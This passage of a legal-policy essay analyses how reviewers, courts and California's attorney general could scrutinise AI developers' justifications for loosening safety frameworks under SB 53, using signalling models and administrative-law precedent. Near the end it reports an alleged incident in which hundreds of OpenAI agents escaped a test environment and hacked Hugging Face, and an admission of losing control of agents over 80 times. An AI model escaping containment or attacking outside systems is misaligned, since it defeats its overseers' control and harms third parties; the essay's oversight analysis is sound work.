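The developer clearly shares only the last of these. Adler's argument from flexibility also supports it, since AI changes much faster than air pollution science, and a company that could not revise its framework would soon be testing for the wrong things. But these arguments support deference only on technical questions. They don't extend to how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a better product or a stronger competitive position, because nobody outside a company can vote on how much risk its chief executive takes. O'Connor wrote that how far the country should rely on nuclear power was a matter for Congress, the agencies to which Congress had delegated it, the state legislatures and, in the end, the public. Rehnquist's defense of NHTSA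 likewise depended on an election, in which voters had chosen a new president whose officials could weigh costs differently.

One reply is that California did delegate something. Legislators could have written safety thresholds into the law, but they let each developer set its own, so a reviewer who rejected a company's thresholds as too weak would be overriding that choice. This seems right, and it is a good reason for a court not to decide afresh how safe a model must be. It is a weaker reason for accepting a poor explanation, because the legislature also required a justification, and that requirement would have little effect if reviewers accepted anything a developer called a justification.

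Another reply is that a company does not need deference. An agency must account for how it uses power delegated by the public, whereas a business that changes its plans is using a freedom it already has. The business judgment rule reflects a similar view when shareholders sue directors. But most of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt are not shareholders and never agreed to bear the risk. The freedom to run a business has also never allowed a company to decide for itself how much danger it may impose on strangers.

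The developer's stake in the answer also matters. Agencies have biases too, and Fisher and colleagues note that technical language has long helped to conceal incompetence, political pressure and the influence of special interests. But NHTSA did not sell the cars it regulated. When a developer concludes that a costly safeguard is unnecessary, the people who understand the evidence best are often the ones who gain most from that conclusion. A reviewer can respect their knowledge and still ask to see the test results.

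A developer could voluntarily address the missing rows of the table by publishing a proposed change before adopting it, inviting outside experts to object, answering the main objections and keeping a file of the evidence. It would then have a much better claim to the deference that the NRC received. The commission held hearings, revised its own table twice over five years and published staff studies of what could go wrong. It also published the doubts of two commissioners, which O'Connor found reassuring because even they thought the zero-release assumption acceptable for its limited purpose. Section 22757.12 does not require a developer to disclose whether anyone inside the company disagreed with a change, so a reviewer with only the published justification cannot tell whether the company's experts were unanimous or evenly split.

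## What a reviewer who knows less can still find out

Suppose a developer does not say whether its own experts opposed a change to its safety framework. A reviewer with a doctorate in machine learning could not find out any more easily than a judge, because both would need to see the company's internal memos. Even with the memos, the judge might be unable to tell which experts had the better argument.

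The judge's difficulty is an expertise gap, which covers whatever a reviewer could not evaluate even if the developer showed them everything. Skilled staff can close this gap, but 10,000 pages of test logs will not help a judge who cannot interpret them. The unseen memos are part of the developer's informational advantage, which is what it knows and the reviewer has not seen. That advantage shrinks only when the reviewer gets access to files, models and people. Skilled staff can do little about it, since even a team of virologists will not learn much from a heavily redacted justification.

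American courts usually know less about the subject than the agencies they review. In a 1981 case about pollution from power plants, the D.C. Circuit had thousands of pages of evidence and admitted, "We are not engineers, computer modelers, economists or statisticians". Having each side's experts explain the science to the judge may not solve the problem. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warns that such contests tend to pick apart good science, and that the courts and agencies that decide them sometimes lack the scientific competence to do it well.

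Many outside AI researchers could interpret a developer's test results but have never seen them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. Such material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. When companies share more, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can strongly influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test AI models and would benefit from wider access, but developers' own publications give little reason to doubt the paper's description.

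### What the developer knows

Not all of this hidden knowledge is technical. Some of it would make sense to any careful reader who was allowed to see it.

| What the developer knows | Why it matters to a changed framework | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The company may already have a model that the old threshold would block | Access to the model, and the skill to test it |
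| Training details | A model may have practiced on material resembling the tests, which makes its scores misleading | Access, and a high level of skill |
| Internal incidents | The safeguard that the company wants to drop may have stopped something last month | Mostly access |
| Discarded test results | The published result may be the most favorable of several | Access, and enough skill to judge the reasons for discarding the others |
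| Commercial motives | A launch date or a large contract may explain the timing of the change | Access, and ordinary business sense |

A reviewer may have to see details that the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details are confidential for legitimate reasons, since publishing a full account of how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it.

Even without access, a reviewer can learn something from what a developer chooses to publish, how precise its statements are and how much effort it makes. Economists have modelled each of these.

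### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality may end up revealing it even if nobody can demand that. The same reasoning applies to a developer with a test result.

Suppose a developer has scored a safeguard from 0 to 10, where 10 means it blocked every attack. The reviewer doesn't know the score and thinks every value is equally likely. The developer can publish the score or withhold it, but cannot publish a false one.

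1. If developers always kept quiet, the reviewer would assume an average score of 5.
2. Any developer with a score above 5 would then gain by publishing it.
3. The reviewer can work this out, so silence now suggests a score between 0 and 5, or 2.5 on average.
4. Developers with scores between 2.5 and 5 now gain by publishing too.

The process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by speaking. The reviewer can therefore treat silence as the worst possible news. But this requires four assumptions:

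- the reviewer knows that the developer has a score
- the developer cannot fake what it publishes
- publishing costs the developer nothing
- the reviewer understands which results are good, and is suspicious enough to assume the worst about missing ones

With safety frameworks, the first assumption often fails because a reviewer may not know which tests the developer ran. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never tested the safeguard. A silent developer may then have no result to report, and the reviewer's estimate of its score settles at about 4.1. Any developer with a lower score can stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

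Publishing also has drawbacks, such as giving away trade secrets or showing attackers where a safeguard is weak. If those drawbacks were equivalent to losing two points on the scale, developers with scores below 4 would not publish. California's duty to describe redactions helps a little, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

A reviewer could address the first assumption by asking the company to list every relevant test it ran before the change, with either the result or a reason for withholding it. A generalist could check that list for gaps, but someone who did not know the field might not notice that nobody had run the most important test.

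### Why reasons that nobody can check stay vague

Developers cannot prove everything in a justification. For example, Anthropic has no test result to publish in support of its prediction that rivals would carry on if it paused. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but it becomes less precise as the interests of the speaker and the listener diverge.

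In a simple example, a developer privately knows how well its safeguards would protect the public after a change, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reviewer wants to act on the true score, but the developer wants the reviewer to act on a score 10 points higher. The developer wouldn't always want the reviewer to believe the score is 100, because a disaster would hurt the company too.

If the reviewer believed exact figures, a developer whose true figure was 50 would say 60. The reviewer would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start to add 20, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. In this example, the developer can credibly say only that its figure is "weak" (0 to 30) or "adequate" (30 to 100). The reviewer then assumes the midpoint of that range, which is 15 for "weak" and 65 for "adequate".

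A developer at exactly 30 would like the reviewer to believe 40. Since 15 and 65 are equally far from 40, it has no reason to prefer either statement. Below 30, "weak" serves it better, and above 30, "adequate" does. Neither side gains by behaving differently, but "adequate" now covers 70 points of the scale. If the developer wanted the reviewer to believe a figure 25 or more points too high, nothing it said would be informative. (These numbers assume that every true figure is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the error.)

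So a vague justification is not always a sign of careless drafting. If a reviewer asks for more detail about a claim that nobody can check, the developer can add details that nobody can check either. Asking for a version of the claim that could turn out to be wrong would be more useful. For example, a developer that expects its rivals to skip a certain safeguard could name the safeguard and a date, and the reviewer could check the prediction when the next change came up.

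Crawford and Sobel's model covers a single conversation with no penalty for lying. Under California's ban on misleading statements, a developer that invents a test result takes a legal risk, but it is still largely free to choose the most convenient of several reasonable forecasts.

### What effort can reveal

A reviewer may also learn from how much work a developer puts into its justification. Law professor Matthew Stephenson developed this idea in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (2006) to explain hard-look review. He argues that an explanation could inform judges even if they understood none of it, because they can see that it took a lot of work to produce. He is replying to critics who call the practice theater because judges who cannot evaluate a technical decision cannot evaluate a technical explanation of it either.

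In his example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, is considering a limit on a pollutant that would save between 0 and 20 lives a year. OSHA knows the true number, but a court thinks every number in that range is equally likely. OSHA thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives, while the court would want 18.

If OSHA adopts the rule, the court can infer that the rule would save between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which is too few for the court to uphold it. If OSHA also submits a long and careful record, the court can't follow the analysis, but it can tell that preparing the record took as much effort as OSHA would make to save four more lives. OSHA would not have made that effort unless the rule saved at least 16 lives, so the court raises its average estimate to 18 and upholds the rule.

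This reasoning works only if the court can roughly judge the agency's effort and the two want broadly similar things. Stephenson thinks a judge can distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from something interns put together in two days. He admits that judges don't describe their decisions this way, but he finds hints of it in their opinions. In *Baltimore Gas*, for instance, the Supreme Court called the "sheer volume" of the nuclear commission's proceedings impressive.

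An example with invented figures shows when effort might separate good changes from bad ones. A developer wants to loosen its framework and knows whether the change is sound. The change is worth 10 to the company if the reviewer accepts it.

| | Sound change | Unsound change |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a convincing explanation if the reviewer can recognize padding | 4 | 15 |
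| Net gain | 6 | −5 |
| Cost of a convincing explanation if the reviewer cannot | 4 | 5 |
| Net gain | 6 | 5 |

When the reviewer can recognize padding, a developer with a sound change gains 6 by explaining it. A developer with an unsound change would lose 5, because it would have to run studies until one supported the change and find an answer to every objection, so it does not try. The reviewer can then trust any change that comes with a convincing explanation.

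If the reviewer cannot tell padding from substance, the effort needed to defend an unsound change falls to 5. Both developers then produce a convincing defense, so the reviewer learns nothing from it about whether a change is sound. If half of all proposed changes were unsound, half of the well-defended ones would be unsound too.

This example differs from Stephenson's basic model, in which every agency needs the same resources to produce a given record, and a reviewer learns from it only how much the agency wants the rule. He comes closer to the example when he considers an "ignorance tax", the extra resources that an agency without real knowledge needs to look expert. He leaves for future work the case where the resources needed depend on exactly what the agency has found.

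The example also suggests that a reviewer can be effective without knowing as much as the developer's staff, or even being able to work out the right answer alone. The reviewer only has to be hard enough to fool that the developer would lose more by defending a bad change than it would gain from making it, which in the example means losing more than 10. A few specialists who know which questions to ask might be enough.

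Length is a particularly poor sign of effort in this industry, because frontier developers sell software that can write hundreds of fluent pages in minutes. Stephenson predicts that once courts realize how easily an agency produces impressive records, the agency will have to produce better ones. A reviewer should give more weight to things that still take a lot of time or money, such as a laboratory trial with human participants or a week of senior researchers answering questions.

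### When the signal shows only what the change is worth to the company

Suppose loosening the commitment in the example were worth 20 to the developer. Even if the reviewer could recognize padding, the developer could spend 15 defending an unsound change and still gain 5. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence that a change is sound when the change would bring in more money.

Stephenson discusses a similar problem with agencies, using an example in which OSHA cares about political benefits as well as lives, and these might be worth anything from 0 to 20 lives to it. OSHA will act if the total reaches 10, while the court cares only about lives and wants 15. He calculates that OSHA can win by spending the equivalent of 10 lives on its record, because the court would then expect 15 lives saved.

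That seems too optimistic. The calculation treats every total between 20 and 40 as equally likely, but if the two benefits vary independently, totals near 20 are much more common than totals near 40. The court should then expect about 13 lives saved, and OSHA would have to put in effort equivalent to 15 lives to persuade it. Stephenson's broader point still holds, because the court can learn something from OSHA's effort, but an unrelated motive weakens that signal more than his figures suggest.

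For a company, the unrelated motive is profit, which may be much larger than any political benefit to an agency. Loosening a commitment is often worth most to a developer when it lets the developer go ahead with its most capable model, which may also be the one that could do the most harm. If so, a company's heavy spending on a justification might reasonably make a reviewer more worried.

The developer's effort has some value as evidence, because the developer would suffer from a catastrophe traced to its model, and part of what its customers pay for is a real benefit to the public. But the effort shows only that the change matters to the company. To learn whether the change is sound, the reviewer should look for steps that would hurt the developer more if its claims were false. Handing over raw test results is one such step, because it does a company little harm if the results support its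 claims and a great deal if they don't. A promise to restore the old safeguard if a later test goes badly works in much the same way, provided someone can enforce it.

### The science charade

One drawback of demanding reasons is that it can make them less honest. Wagner (1995) argues in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* that US agencies have exaggerated how much science contributes to their limits on toxic chemicals in order to avoid answering for the policy choices involved.

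Formaldehyde is one of Wagner's examples. Experiments can show how high doses affect the number of nasal tumors in laboratory mice, but they cannot measure what low doses do to people. To set a limit, officials must choose how to extrapolate from one to the other. They must also decide how much risk is acceptable, such as harm to one person in a million. The published limit can then look like something scientists measured. Wagner doesn't think this is always deliberate, since officials may not notice where the evidence stops and their assumptions begin.

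Donald Elliott, the top lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1989 to 1991, partly blames the judicial deference in *Baltimore Gas* for this problem. In *Science, Agencies, and the Courts*, a 2001 panel discussion by Elliott, Raul and colleagues, he says that if judges defer more to technical reasons than to policy reasons, agencies will make decisions on political grounds and defend them on technical ones. Elliott attended many meetings at which the head of the EPA or the deputy chose between options, and he could not remember one with a significant discussion of the science. Afterward he would describe the decision in a sentence or two to a lawyer who had not been there, and the lawyer would write the official justification. He said judicial review had almost become "a form of literary criticism". This is one man's recollection, and he was arguing for scientists to have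 more influence, but few people were in a better position to know how the EPA made and justified its decisions.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a reviewer defers to a developer on what its tests show but not on how much danger the public should accept, the developer has a strong incentive to present its judgments about acceptable danger as test results. It might write that its tests found "no significant increase in risk", even though the tests only measure the increase and the developer decides how large an increase is significant.

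Wagner would require agencies to separate the science from the policy in their explanations, and have courts check that they have done so accurately. Anthropic's Risk Reports already make a similar separation. But Wagner points out that usually only experts can tell where the science ends and the policy begins. A reviewer with full access but no technical staff would struggle to notice a value judgment in the design of a test.

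Elliott thinks the EPA's scientists had little influence because the agency kept them apart from the people who made policy. A representative of the agency's science office said nothing during one meeting, then asked him in the hall afterward how he could let through a decision with no scientific support. A developer can separate facts from values in writing and still include its safety researchers in the meeting where executives decide. Elliott also argues that courts should not defer to an agency's expertise if all of its scientists disagreed with the decision, which is a good reason for a reviewer to ask about dissent.

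### Does demanding reasons slow everything down?

Critics also argue that hard-look review "ossifies" rule-making, because agencies spend so long defending each rule against lawsuits that they write too few rules or find ways to avoid writing any. McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, cite research on the highway safety agency that lost the airbag case. The research found that second-guessing by judges was a significant reason the agency gave up on systematic safety rules and turned to recalling defective cars.

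Stephenson describes another example, in which OSHA tried to set exposure limits for 428 workplace air contaminants in one rule. An appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not adequately explained the risk from each substance. The judges acknowledged that the agency lacked the resources to analyze all 428 in detail, but held that the law required it to do so.

Statistical studies have found less of a problem. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed and issued through public comment from 1950 to 1990, before and after 1976, when ossification had supposedly set in. It found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) studied federal agencies from 1983 to 2006. Procedural constraints seemed, if anything,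 to speed rules up, although the effect might fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, whose answers suggest that those agencies still issue numerous rules.

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study from 2000 that looked at 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies. The study concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals."

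Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, says that nothing in the Interior Department study undermines the theory. One test he proposes is whether agencies issue rules by the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely do. That is a fair test of whether agencies are slow, but it doesn't show that courts are the cause, since a deadline may be unrealistic or an agency short of staff.

A better objection to the reassuring studies is that they count the rules agencies wrote and miss the ones agencies never attempted. Stephenson makes this point about studies of rules that courts sent back. A simple count also gives a minor rule the same weight as one covering 428 chemicals. Rossi, a law professor who surveyed decisions by the federal energy regulator, found some support for a mild version of the theory but rejected the claim that review paralyzes agencies. That seems about right. Strict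 review probably makes ambitious rules harder to make, but agencies have kept working under it for decades.

Stephenson suggests that some of this deterrence may be useful, because a court that knew all the facts might well have rejected a rule that is not worth the trouble of explaining. In the invented example, a developer would not make a sound loosening worth only 3, because the burden of explaining it would be 4. Forgoing that change would be a small loss to the company and perhaps no loss to the public.

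A reviewer who delays the loosening of a safety framework keeps the existing protection in place for longer, whereas a court that delays a new safety rule leaves people without its protection. The case against slow review is therefore weaker when a developer wants to relax its safeguards, though it still has some force if the old safeguard is badly designed or keeps a useful product off the market.

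The state laws require a justification for any material change, including one that makes a framework stricter. A reviewer who was as demanding about changes that tighten a framework as about changes that loosen it might discourage a developer from adding a safeguard. The reviewer could ask for less justification when a change tightens the framework, although the Supreme Court declined to make that distinction for agencies in the airbag case. The reviewer would also need to work out whether a change tightens or loosens the framework, and Anthropic's revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows that this can take expertise.

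Developers might also copy the highway safety agency and stop making rules. A company could write its framework so broadly that it never needed to change the text, then decide case by case what the text required. It could become much less cautious without making a material modification, so it would never owe anyone a justification.

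## Courts and attorneys general

A dispute in February 2026 suggests how a developer might become less cautious without editing its safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

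OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

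If the framework had always meant what OpenAI said it meant, the company changed nothing and owed nobody a justification. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI either broke its framework or modified it in a safety report for a single product. A court could decide which reading is correct, but nobody appears to have asked one to. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

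### Who can take a developer to court

The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, so a plaintiff who wants a court to review a developer's justification needs another law that gives them a right to sue.

SB 53 gives that right to one official. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general may sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. A large developer is liable if it:

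- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the law requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report a safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The attorney general could treat a missing justification as a failure to publish, and a dishonest one as a misleading statement. An honest but weak justification is harder to punish, because the attorney general would have to argue that it doesn't meet the requirement to publish a justification. The section provides only for monetary penalties and does not give a court the power to restore the old framework.

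New York also relies on its attorney general. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state lets members of the public sue under these laws over a bad justification. The Illinois act mainly adds a yearly independent audit, which would give its enforcers an account of compliance that the developer did not write.

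California lets whistleblowers sue if a developer retaliates against them, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An employee fired after warning that a change to safety commitments was dangerous could bring the company's internal reasoning about the change into court.

California's older laws apply more broadly. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of almost any other law can make a practice unlawful. The attorney general can sue under it, as can private parties that have lost money or property. In 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet the loss requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.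 Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties, but they can seek an injunction ordering the business to stop the practice.

It is unclear whether a private group could base such a claim on SB 53. California courts often allow these claims even when the underlying law gives the public no right to sue, unless the legislature has clearly ruled them out. SB 53's section on penalties lets only the attorney general seek them and does not mention injunctions, so a group could argue that it can still seek an injunction. A developer would answer that the legislature wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer.

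Plaintiffs used the Unfair Competition Law twice in November 2026. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

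Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute rather than SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's allegations, and California does not appear to have collected any penalty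 under SB 53.

The nuisance claim would involve much stricter review than anything in SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge who agreed would be deciding how much risk is worth taking, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. Although the claim is about OpenAI's conduct rather than its explanations, a company's published reasons for loosening a safeguard would probably become evidence if an accident followed shortly afterward.

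### Good faith as a standard of review

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption works as a standard of review because it determines how wrong a developer can be before it becomes liable.

The exception requires both good faith, which depends on what the developer believed, and reasonableness, which depends on whether it had adequate grounds for that belief. Suppose a developer relaxes its threshold for biological weapons and writes that its model gave novices no meaningful help in tests, but a software bug is later found to have spoiled those tests.

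- If staff ran the usual checks and missed the bug, the statement was false, but the exception probably protects it.
- If a researcher had reported the bug two weeks earlier and nobody looked into it, the statement was probably unreasonable.
- If executives had read the researcher's report and published the claim anyway, they did not act in good faith.

The developer would probably have to prove that it qualifies, since California courts usually place that burden on whoever claims an exception.

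This differs from the test in the airbag case, *State Farm*, which is about the quality of an agency's explanation.

| | *State Farm* | SB 53's ban and exception |
|---|---|---|
| A true but weak explanation | Can fail | Passes |
| Silence about an obvious alternative | Fails | Passes, unless the silence makes the rest misleading |
| A hidden motive | Rarely matters | Can show a lack of good faith |
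| Evidence | The agency's own record | Whatever the parties can obtain |
| Reasons that lawyers think of later | Not accepted | Allowed, but poor evidence of what the company believed at the time |

Courts occasionally consider an agency's hidden motives. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived the reason. Under SB 53, a judge would have to consider a developer's honesty whenever it relied on the good-faith exception. But the highway safety agency's withdrawal of its airbag rule would probably have survived SB 53, because the agency was faulted for failing to discuss airbags rather than for making a false statement.

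The word "reasonable" also allows a judge some of the deference shown in *Baltimore Gas*. If experts could fairly read a set of biology tests in two ways, a judge could find either reading reasonable without deciding which is correct.

Predictions are harder to call false than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A California judge might borrow this rule. Anthropic's prediction that rivals would carry on if the company paused might then be misleading if Anthropic did not mention an internal study that reached the opposite conclusion. The prediction would not be misleading just because it turned out to be wrong.

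The exception covers only statements. Breaking a framework is a separate violation, and section 22757.15 has no good-faith exception for it. So if a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that it had honestly read the framework differently, though this might reduce the fine.

The court would also need to decide how much weight to give OpenAI's reading of its own words. Judges sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own rule, but only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the agency did not adopt the interpretation merely to defend itself. In contract cases, courts may read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The contract approach seems better here because it would discourage vague drafting, which deference would reward.

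### Would one line be enough?

Suppose a developer loosens a threshold and publishes this as its whole justification: "We revised this threshold to reflect our current understanding of the risk."

The developer would point out that SB 53 lists ten topics for a framework and sets out the contents of the transparency report that must accompany a new model, but does not specify what a justification must contain. This suggests that legislators chose not to require detail there. Courts also tend to read penalty laws narrowly when the wording is unclear, so that nobody is fined without fair warning. Even the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, which a company can meet by choosing its own plan, changing it as needed and being honest about it.

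The attorney general would reply that the developer has to publish the new framework anyway, so the justification must include something that the new text doesn't. The law requires a justification "for that modification", and the sentence above would fit any change by any company.

The attorney general probably has the better argument about that sentence, but winning would achieve little. The sentence most likely requires a developer to give a reason specific to the change, but not necessarily a good one. "We raised the threshold because the old one was delaying a product" would comply. Requiring a specific reason still has some value, because such a reason can turn out to be false, and the ban on misleading statements then applies.

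### What a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the amount of the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation.

Suppose a developer could loosen a safeguard, give a false reason, and release a model two weeks early, earning an extra $20 million. The figure is invented, but SB 53's framework rules cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. With a 25% chance of a $1 million fine, the developer's expected loss would be $250,000, one-eightieth of its gain. Even if the fine were certain, the developer would gain $19 million after paying it.

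An attorney general could try to prove many violations. The table shows how many violations would make the expected penalties match the $20 million if the court imposed the maximum for each one.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed if a penalty is certain | Violations needed if the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million each | 20 | 80 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million each | 8 | 28 |
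| Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 each | 8,000 | 32,000 |

A changed framework has one justification, so it would be hard to find 20 violations of SB 53. Finding thousands of violations of the Unfair Competition Law may be easier, because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising. The penalties were for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a false safety claim appeared in enough sales material, a developer could owe far more under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53.

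In its suit against OpenAI, California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This remedy deters a company only if it expects to be caught. In the example, a developer that lost its $20 million gain and paid a $1 million fine would lose $21 million. With a 25% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $5.25 million, well below the $20 million gain, so breaking the law is still profitable. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 95% for breaking the law to become unprofitable.

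These figures leave out legal fees, bad publicity, lost customers and the weeks executives spend with lawyers. For a company that sells itself as careful, those losses may well be larger than the fine, though they also depend on somebody finding out.

### How a judge would learn what happened

A case against a developer would not have the file that an agency compiles for the court, so the two sides would gather evidence by demanding documents from each other and questioning witnesses under oath. This is slow, but it can uncover internal memos and discarded test results that a company would leave out of a file it compiled itself. In principle, this lets courts reduce the developer's informational advantage more than most other reviewers can. Judges can also keep trade secrets under seal, so a company cannot refuse to produce a document simply because it is confidential.

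Even a state can struggle to get a developer's documents. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The department's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the department's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and has published detailed technical reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

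A judge who has the documents still has to understand them. Courts have several ways to handle technical evidence, but none was designed for a subject that changes as quickly as frontier AI.

Each side usually hires experts, and the judge decides whether their testimony is reliable enough to admit. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether an expert's method can be tested, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. Under *Sargon* (2012), California's leading case, state judges must exclude speculative opinions. Much of the evidence about frontier models might be hard to admit under either test. OpenAI's proxies for autonomy have no established error rate, and an expert who predicted how rivals would respond to a pause would have little evidence to rely on. If a judge excluded the experts on both sides, whoever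 had the burden of proof would lose. It would therefore be hard for the attorney general to prove that a forecast was false, or for the developer to prove that a false forecast was reasonable.

Judges can also appoint their own experts. During the litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996, and about two years later they reported that the evidence did not link implants to the diseases at issue. Such appointments are uncommon. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, about one federal judge in five had ever made one. Neutral experts on AI may be hard to find, because many of the people with the right knowledge work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. A panel that took two years might also report after the developer had replaced both the model and the framework.

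A court can delegate long or specialized tasks to a special master, called a referee in California. This may be most useful after the main dispute is over. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement created a committee of three technical experts who could inspect its source code and check that the company was complying. If a court ordered a developer to restore a safeguard, a similar committee could verify that the developer had done so.

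The attorney general's expertise matters before a judge's does, because a case the office fails to spot never reaches a judge. Bonta told Reuters in early 2026 that his office was building in-house expertise through an AI oversight and accountability program, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. A few specialists there might improve review more than a better-informed judge would.

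### Can a state make a company explain itself?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. A developer could argue that its reasons for accepting some risk of catastrophe are opinions on a fiercely debated public issue, and that a state has no right to demand them.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that if lawyers advertised that losing clients would owe no fee, Ohio could require the ads to mention that those clients might still owe court costs. Under that case, a state can usually make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Outside this category, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test to a California law that made pregnancy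 centers tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is probably the decision that most threatens the duty to justify. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court that covers California found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court distinguished a company's existing policies from its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. A justification is a statement of reasons, so a developer would cite this distinction first.

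The state could reply that SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and write its own reasons, whereas in *X Corp.* California had chosen the contentious categories that companies had to address. That is only partly convincing, because the state still chose the topic of catastrophic risk. A stronger reply is that much of a justification can be factual, such as what a company's tests found and what it changed as a result. The state could also point to federal law, which since 2002 has required a public company with no financial expert on its audit committee to explain why.

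xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to strike down a related California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, covering 12 categories of information (Goodwin 2026). xAI argues, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets and compels its speech. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade secrets argument because it lets developers redact them, but more vulnerable to the speech argument because an explanation of why a risk is acceptable is less purely factual than a list of datasets.

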